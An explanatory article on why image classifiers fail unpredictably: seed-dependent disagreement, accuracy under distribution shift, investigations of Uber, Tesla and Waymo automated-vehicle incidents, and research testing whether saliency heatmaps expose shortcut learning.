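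Even without a distribution shift, the random seed that sets a model's starting weights can change the diagnosis it gives a patient. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image. Each group of 50 shared the same design and data, and differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, 998 of 1,000 models had accuracies statistically indistinguishable from the best in their group, and a high validation score did not reliably predict a high test score. Yet at least two of the 50 models disagreed on 1.2% of the images in the most stable group, which classified blood cells, and on 50% in the least stable, which classified breast ultrasounds.

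Small test sets explain part of this. The breast ultrasound test set had only 156 images, so even large differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Lockfisch and colleagues also call their main statistical test conservative. Under a different test, based on the individual images where two models differ, only 12% of the models in one group of CT classifiers were indistinguishable from the best. The models' disagreements over individual patients do not depend on either test.

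The seed also matters for published comparisons. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate that 86% of medical-imaging classification papers had a more than 5% risk of wrongly claiming to beat an earlier method. That estimate ignored the effect of the seed, and accounting for it means such a claim needs more evidence. The size of the effect depends on the task. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* compared two systems that outline brain tumours, using scans from African hospitals. For the tumour core, changing the seed made as much difference as changing the system, but the seed mattered far less for the whole tumour.

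### How common is underspecification?

The main objection comes from research on accuracy on the line. If accuracy on new images follows accuracy on old ones, engineers can learn most of what they need to know from the standard test. Miller and colleagues reviewed the vision results of D'Amour and colleagues and called the evidence nuanced. Some kinds of damage in ImageNet-C produce a wide spread in accuracy, but others follow a fairly clean line, and average accuracy on ObjectNet is still predictable from accuracy on ImageNet. They accept the retina result. For skin disease, the four tests for differences between models gave p-values of 0.54, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.03, and the chance of at least one of four tests falling below 0.05 by luck is about 19%.

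Average accuracy can be predictable even when two models disagree about individual pictures, because the models can make the same number of mistakes on different images. That predictability is useful to someone choosing a model by its average accuracy, but it does not help an operator judge a single answer about a single image.

Miller and colleagues partly explain when the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures breaks down. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy on the noisy pictures followed accuracy on the clean ones only loosely, with an R² of 0.44. When they gave the noise the same patterns of variation as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. In their simplified model, the relationship breaks down because some properties hardly vary in the training pictures. A classifier can put almost any weight on such a property without affecting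 its test score, so two classifiers with equal scores may weigh it very differently. If the property starts to vary in use, their accuracies diverge.

The model with the best standard score can be the wrong choice. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which the models that did better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data. On such datasets, the common practice of selecting models by their held-out score would miss the ones that handle unfamiliar data better. Researchers have no reliable rule for telling in advance whether a hospital or a road will produce this kind of shift.

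### Why nobody can look the fault up

Suppose a payroll program miscalculates the pension of anyone born on 29 February. An engineer can enter that date, reproduce the error, trace it to the line of code that handles leap years, and correct it. The engineer can also tell from that line who else is affected.

An image classifier's code specifies the network's layers and arithmetic, and it would be the same whether the network recognised collapsed lungs or chest drains. The difference lies in the weights. One of the smaller networks in Lockfisch and colleagues' study has 5.3 million of them, and nobody wrote them or recorded what any of them is for.

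Testers also have no written specification to compare the model with. They can check a payroll program against the pension rules, but the NIH labels record only whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, treated or untreated. A network that detects the drains used in treatment therefore matches most of the labels.

An engineer can usually reproduce a single error, since the same weights give the same answer for the same picture. But a small change to the picture, such as rotating a 3D object, can change whether the answer is right, so one failure is a poor guide to which other images will fail. Retraining with the same code and data but a new random seed may remove the error and create others.

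Updates are hard to check for the same reason. Software engineers rerun their old tests after each change, and a program that passes them usually still works. But when Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a small network with a larger one for chest X-rays, average accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 82.8%, yet for 5.2% of the cases, either all 50 small networks had agreed and the large ones did not, or the reverse.

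Ordinary programs also have faults that are hard to reproduce, such as those that depend on the exact timing of two processes. But once an engineer has found one, its cause is in code that other people can read. By contrast, engineers have to infer a classifier's rule by experiment, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they moved a marker from one X-ray to another and watched the output change.

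## What did investigators find when automated vehicles failed?

DeGrave and colleagues could trace a fault by editing X-rays because their classifier was the whole system. In an automated car, the networks that recognise objects are only part of the system, so investigators have to find which part failed before they can ask why. US agencies have published records on a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber test car, Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust, and driverless Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses.

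### The parts of an automated car

An automated car may have cameras, radar and lidar. Radar sends out radio waves, lidar sends out pulses of laser light, and both measure distance by timing the reflections. Perception software uses the sensor readings to find objects, track them and label them, for example as vehicles or pedestrians. Prediction software then estimates where each object will go next, and planning software picks the car's path and speed. People also take part as drivers, as test operators in the driver's seat or as remote assistants who answer questions.

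A driverless car might pass a school bus that has stopped to let children off, with its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side, extended. A parent watching from the pavement couldn't tell which part of the car's system had failed. Only someone with the car's records could identify the fault.

| Part at fault | What the records might show |
|---|---|
| Perception | The software labelled the bus a truck, or did not detect the flashing lights |
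| Prediction | It detected the bus and the lights but expected the bus to move off |
| Planning | It expected the bus to stay, but another rule, such as not blocking traffic, outranked the rule to wait |
| A person | A remote assistant told the car that the lights were off |

Each fault needs a different repair. For example, more training pictures of school buses would not help a car that had recognised the bus and stopped for it.

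### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. An Uber test operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its report on the crash in November 2019.

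The sensors worked, and radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The system tracked her until the car hit her but never labelled her a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, explains that the software predicted an object's path partly from its label. It sorted objects into vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and "other". It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it adjusted this predicted path using the object's earlier positions.

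Whenever the software changed an object's label, it ignored the object's earlier positions. It also treated any object labelled "other" as stationary. The table shows the labels and predicted paths that the system recorded as the woman walked from the car's left towards its lane.

| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other | Standing still |
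| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Lidar | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Lidar | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

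Each time the software changed its label for her, it lost the evidence that she was moving sideways. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, because vehicles and bicycles usually do. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, none of the predicted paths crossed the car's. The system then planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room.

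The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because the company worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system made no sound to alert the operator when the delay began. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The system then planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only when that would prevent a collision.

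By a rough calculation, a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have let the car stop within Uber's own braking limits. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to build up by 5 metres per second squared each second. At 2.5 seconds, when the software predicted a bicycle travelling along the next lane, the car was about 47 metres from the woman and would have needed about 42 metres to stop. When the system registered the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away and would have needed about 27 metres, even if it had immediately braked at the full permitted rate.

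### How investigators traced the Tempe crash

Investigators built the timeline from the system's recorded labels, predicted paths and planned actions, along with a playback of the sensor readings, all supplied by Uber. They also checked the operator's account against recorded data. She said she had been using the tablet that displayed the system's information, but the tablet's records showed no alerts or entries just before the crash, and her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. Video from inside the car showed her looking down from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

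After visiting the crash site at the same time of night and testing the car's brakes there, the investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to prevent the crash. They found visibility considerably better than in the recordings from the car's forward-facing cameras, where she becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. The recordings alone could have misled them into thinking that no driver could have seen her much earlier.

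Uber then replayed the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. The new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The sensor data were therefore good enough to identify her as a pedestrian, but the replay does not show which repair mattered, because the new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, and included other changes.

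Either of the first two faults might have been harmless without the other. If the old software had consistently labeled the woman a pedestrian, it could have predicted from her observed speed that she would cross, although it did not assume that pedestrians away from crosswalks would do so. If it had kept her earlier positions, it might have predicted her sideways movement despite the wrong labels. An engineer could test this by replaying the crash with only one of the two faults fixed.

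The NTSB says the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not consider. This explains the wrong path better than the wrong label, because the NTSB also says the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It attributes the wrong labels to the general difficulty of recognising objects. The effect of each switch on the predicted path is therefore clearer than the reason the label kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and "other".

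The crash is also weak evidence about image classifiers. The software combined radar, lidar and camera data, but the labels in the timeline come from radar and lidar, not from the cameras. The scene was also familiar to Uber. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and Uber trained operators to expect them.

Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's factory system, which detects pedestrians and brakes automatically, to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the car's brake unit could not choose between two sets of commands. Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, later re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model either avoided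 the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also cited contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that seldom fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Other contributing factors were the woman's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The statement of probable cause does not mention the system's wrong labels. The NTSB reasoned that anyone testing an unfinished system should expect such errors, so it judged Uber on whether it had another way to catch them.

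### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It can steer and brake, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and it added a program to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver.

In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust while FSD was on. In one of them, the Tesla killed a pedestrian.

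By March 2026 the investigators had found nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary stage, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

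A camera pointed at a low sun may record very little of the car in front, and labelling the image cannot restore the missing detail. The defect NHTSA alleges is that the detector did not register how poor the images were and warn the driver in time, which is narrower than a failure to recognise objects. The agency does not count ordinary rain or darkness as reduced visibility, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

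The Tempe investigators had a full playback of the one crash they studied, but for the nine Tesla crashes NHTSA has had to rely heavily on the company's own analysis. Tesla submitted its report of the fatal crash of November 28, 2023, the following June, and began developing an update to the detector a day later. It estimated that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Affecting a crash need not mean preventing it, and the estimate suggests that the update would have made no difference in the other six.

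The count of nine crashes is uncertain because Tesla described limits in its internal data and labelling that prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. Two of the nine crashes came from Tesla and the other seven from mandatory crash reports or the press. Nobody can calculate a reliable crash rate from this count, which also leaves out every case in which the driver noticed the fog and braked.

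In April 2025, Tesla said publicly that it had developed a different remedy, "direct photon counting", and that this eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA had no information on when Tesla had deployed it or which cars had it.

### What NHTSA has asked Tesla

In March 2026 NHTSA raised the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, and on July 2 it sent Tesla 24 requests for information. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) covers most of the possible sources of the fault.

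Some of NHTSA's requests concern the sensors. The agency asks for every message, test and report connected with "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had already handed over. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. It also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight.

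Other requests concern the detector's training and threshold. NHTSA asks how many training, validation and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust, and how many correct detections, misses and false alarms the detector produced. A detector trained on few dusty scenes could fail because dust is out of distribution, but one trained on many could also fail if engineers had set its threshold high to avoid needless warnings. The agency has therefore asked Tesla to describe every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and any resulting loss of correct detections.

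When the system correctly detects a problem, the driver also has to notice the alert. According to NHTSA's request, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla studied how the changes affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

The agency also examines what drivers may have believed about FSD. It lists 15 public statements about the system and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed him would have less reason to take over in fog.

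Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation of about 3.2 million vehicles as still under way. NHTSA has not yet reported its findings. The records so far show that the warnings came too late or not at all, but not which part was responsible.

In a more recent crash, on October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, past cones, flares and emergency lights, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on. The system may have failed to recognise the closure or to notice that the driver was asleep, or the car may not have been using any automation.

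### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus that has its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car crossed in front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. The agency opened an investigation in October. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA judged that other Waymo cars had likely done the same.

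Waymo itself traced the fault and filed its account in December as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles. The report describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to Waymo, the sensors designed to detect people and avoid collisions were fully functional throughout.

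The cause was the way two parts of the software worked together. Waymo's cars are supposed to avoid holding up certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

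Waymo's engineers found this in October while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing buses. The timing was a strong clue, because the rule about not holding up buses had been in the software before without causing this behaviour. A change to prediction set off the fault, but Waymo made the repair in planning, where moving out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over waiting for a school bus with its lights flashing. Planning is a sensible place for the repair because it should work there even when a prediction is wrong. The fault also shows how a change to one part of the software can expose a weak rule in another, even if that rule had seemed harmless.

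The cars had nobody in the driver's seat to alert. Waymo installed the update on all affected cars between November 5 and November 17. On November 24, NHTSA emailed the company to ask about a fix and about the school district's request that Waymo stop driving at school-run times (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on December 2. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

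### The passes that continued after the repair

The Austin Independent School District had counted 19 passes since the start of the school year, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo's chief safety officer told the station that the updates had made the cars perform better than human drivers around school buses.

Waymo cars kept illegally passing school buses after the company announced a fix on November 5. The school district's lawyer complained that month of five violations since the announcement, but some cars did not receive the update until November 17, so those violations may have involved cars without the fix. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists violations after the update, on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, for a total of 24 since August.

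The recall report may not have covered every way the cars passed school buses. It describes cars that stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on. But Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the district, said some Waymo cars did not stop at all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A car that never stops for a bus might not have recognised it or its signals, and a new rule about when to move off would not help.

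In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo the district's buses and a parking lot for tests. The company brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and they worked for four hours. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it was collecting data on various light patterns and conditions. This suggests the company suspected a problem with recognising the signals, which is a different fault from the one in its recall report. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed. These do not show that the test was useless, since Waymo was still reviewing the data in January.

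### When the wrong answer came from a person

One of the later cases of an automated vehicle passing a stopped school bus had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, in daylight and clear weather. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

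The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

The assistant's wrong answer is the obvious cause, since the car was standing still and its software had sent the right question, but it may not be the only one. A system that could recognise the signals reliably would not have needed the assistant's help, and a more cautious design could have kept the car waiting while its sensors still detected a stop arm. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary findings do not explain why the assistant answered "No".

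Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning had human drivers. Four passed while the Waymo car was waiting, and the fifth followed the Waymo car. Across Austin, the school district had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing buses, compared with 24 for Waymo. These totals don't show who is safer, because that depends on how many stopped buses each group met, and Waymo has far fewer cars in the city.

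Assistant Chief Travis Pickford of the school district's police told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people cited in the first semester were not cited again. A person who has paid a fine may take more care, but Waymo's cars share the same software, so any of them can repeat a fault until the company finds and repairs it. A repair also reaches every car within days, but it helps only if it addresses the actual cause.

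### The inquiry into the repair

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had solved the problem. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that most of the incidents happened after the remedy date. NHTSA also wants to identify what caused them.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement in Austin, where every school bus has cameras that record passing vehicles. But those eight months include the summer holidays, and passing a school bus does not always lead to a citation. In the first case in Waymo's recall report, a car slowed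 to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on, and it received no citation.

Waymo issued another recall in June 2026 because a software fault let its vehicles enter areas closed for roadworks, according to the Albanian news site Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026). "Software fault" could mean that the cars did not detect the barriers, or that they detected them and planned a path through anyway. Drivers and regulators need to know which it was to judge whether a repair is likely to work.

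NHTSA can find the causes of the school bus incidents by reviewing them one at a time. If a car never detected the flashing lights, Waymo needs better perception. If a car detected them, waited and then moved off, the November repair did not work as intended. If it moved off because a remote assistant gave a wrong answer, Waymo has to change what its assistants see, how they are trained or how much weight the software gives to their answers.

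## Can a heatmap show people why a classifier erred?

Waymo's engineers can look up what a car detected and what it planned, but a classifier that reads an X-ray outputs only a score. Developers often add a heatmap to try to explain the score. In theory, a doctor who sees that the heatmap highlights a hospital's tag instead of the lungs will distrust the answer. Since 2018, several groups have tested whether this works, mostly with poor results.

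### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) described a widely used method for convolutional networks in *Grad-CAM*. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, which are small grids of numbers that each record where in the picture one filter responded. In the networks they studied, each grid had 14 by 14 cells. Aᵏᵢⱼ is the number in row *i* and column *j* of map *k*, and yᶜ is the network's score for class *c* before the softmax.

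Grad-CAM starts with the gradient ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, which measures how much the class score would rise if that one number rose slightly. It averages the gradients over all *Z* cells of a map to give the map a weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative totals to zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

A program enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the picture and displays it as colours.

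Suppose a tiny network has two feature maps of four cells each. One responds to hair and the other to printed letters. For the class "horse", the hair map has a weight of 0.2 and the letter map has a weight of 0.6.

| Cell | Hair map | Letter map | Heatmap for "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
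| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cell with the letters is brightest, as it might be for a classifier that recognises horses by a source tag. If letters counted against "horse", with a weight of −0.6, the bottom-left total would be −1.8 and Grad-CAM would leave that corner blank, because its heatmap does not show evidence against the class.

A heatmap also marks only a place, so a person has to guess which property of that place mattered. The bottom-left cell would look the same if the network had responded to the colour of the ink or to traces of file compression. This matters for chest X-rays because Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital. Colour over the lungs could mean that the network detected pneumonia or that it detected which scanner was used.

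A user can request a heatmap for any class, including one that the network considers very unlikely. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a network classified it as an airliner with more than 99.99% confidence. Heatmaps from their method, Grad-CAM, still marked the correct animals when requested for the dog and the cat. The researchers counted this as robustness, but a correct heatmap for the dog does not explain why the network classified the photograph as an airliner.

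### Gradients, LIME and SHAP

Plain gradient methods calculate how much a small change in each pixel would change the score, without using the feature maps that Grad-CAM relies on. Their heatmaps are finer than Grad-CAM's but noisier, so SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps from many copies of the picture with random noise added. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the output of Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM's.

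*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, a method that explains a network's output without examining its internals. LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and fits a weighted sum to the network's outputs. The weights show how much each patch contributed. LIME cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone is a property of the whole picture.

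SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory. A part's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the expected output, over every order in which the parts could be revealed. Suppose a model gives an X-ray a score of 0.1 with nothing revealed, 0.5 with only the lungs, 0.3 with only a marker and 0.9 with both. The lungs add 0.4 if they come first and 0.6 if they come second, so their value is 0.5. The marker's value is 0.3. The starting score and the parts' values always add up to the full score, in this case 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.9. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that Shapley values are the only way to divide the score into a sum that has this property and two other reasonable ones. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee that its values add up to the score. Exact Shapley values take too long to compute for a large model, so programs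 approximate them, often by assuming that the parts vary independently.

### Heatmaps from scrambled networks

A heatmap can explain a network's errors only if it depends on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from output to input. A network with random weights cannot recognise a bird, so a heatmap that explains how the trained network recognised one should change completely once the weights are random.

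Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank picture and the real one, gave a mixed result. Its ranking of pixels, from strongest evidence for the class to strongest evidence against it, stopped resembling the original almost at once. But the outline of the bird stayed visible, so a person comparing the two heatmaps by eye could have missed the difference.

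In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training pictures, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, as though the network had learned to recognise it. If a heatmap looks the same whether a network was trained on the real diagnoses for CT scans or on randomly assigned ones, it cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

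Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Its output looked very similar to the heatmaps that had failed. People expect an explanation of the label "bird" to highlight the bird, so a tracing of the bird's outline looks right to them whatever the network has learned.

This weakens some of the early evidence in favour of heatmaps. Selvaraju and colleagues had shown 54 online workers pairs of visualisations, one from VGG-16 and one from the less accurate AlexNet, for pictures that both networks had classified correctly. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale where 2 meant VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Both methods later failed the randomisation test. The two networks also differ in design, so the workers may have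 noticed differences caused by the design rather than by what each network had learned.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

A heatmap that depends on the classifier's weights may still fail to reveal a fault. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. To test whether explanations would help the engineer discover this, they planted shortcuts themselves, so they knew in advance what the explanations should reveal.

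The experiments used hand X-rays that show a child's stage of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each experiment added one of three shortcuts to the training pictures of a single class: a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. Among the hand X-rays, for example, only those in the "pre-puberty" class got the tag.

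They then checked that the model really used the shortcut. They took pictures without the shortcut that the model had assigned to some other class, added the shortcut, and counted how often the answer changed to the class that went with it. This share is the spurious score:

spurious score = P( answer with shortcut added = *j* | answer without it ≠ *j* )

where *j* is the class linked to the shortcut. The researchers called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class.

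They compared heatmaps with a standard index of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. They defined three reliability measures:

- The known-shortcut measure compares the spurious model's heatmap, on a picture that contains the shortcut, with an ideal heatmap that marks only the shortcut. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the heatmaps of the spurious and normal models on ordinary pictures without the shortcut. A high value is bad, because an engineer would see nothing unusual.
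- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' heatmaps on pictures that contain the shortcut. A high value is bad, because the normal model then appears to rely on the shortcut too.

The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. Its last column is for Guided Backpropagation, which had already failed the randomisation test.

| Shortcut and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop. |
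|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known shortcut | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well when the picture contained it. They did not reveal the blur, even though the researchers knew where to look. False alarms were also common. The normal model ignored the tag, but its heatmaps still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. A network can respond to a sharp-edged object in the corner of an X-ray without using that object to reach its answer.

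The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown shortcut, but by their own rule of thumb, a value of 0.37 means the two models' heatmaps did look different. This difference would rarely help in practice, because engineers seldom have a clean copy of the model for comparison, and an odd-looking heatmap of a hand without a tag does not suggest that tags are the problem.

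The researchers therefore also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants were warned about possible shortcuts. Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad heatmaps, a ranking of the training pictures that most influenced the answer, or a concept method, which measures how much a class depends on a property the user names. The table gives the median ratings.

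| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept method | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations rated the spurious model 3, the middle of the scale, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. The explanations made them a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Only the group given both the warning and the concept method rejected it. People who saw heatmaps did not, even when they had been warned what kind of fault to look for.

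Explanations thus helped mainly when someone already knew which shortcut to look for. To catch the hospital tag with a heatmap, an engineer has to choose an X-ray that contains a tag and request the heatmap for "pre-puberty". An engineer who doesn't suspect the tags would do both only by luck. The concept method has the same weakness, because the user must think to test "hospital tag" as a concept. The study did not test Grad-CAM, so its results apply most directly to pixel-level heatmaps.

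### Heatmaps at a new hospital

Operators have a different use for heatmaps. A radiologist needs to recognise when a model's answer is likely to be wrong, but does not need to find every fault in the model. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tests whether heatmaps can provide that warning.

The researchers trained two models, a DenseNet-121 convolutional network and a vision transformer, on chest X-rays from the NIH. They tested both on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. The models looked for up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs. Each pairing of an X-ray with a finding counted as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per model. When a model reported a finding, it was wrong 47% to 66% of the time, depending on the model and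 the site, so there were many errors to detect.

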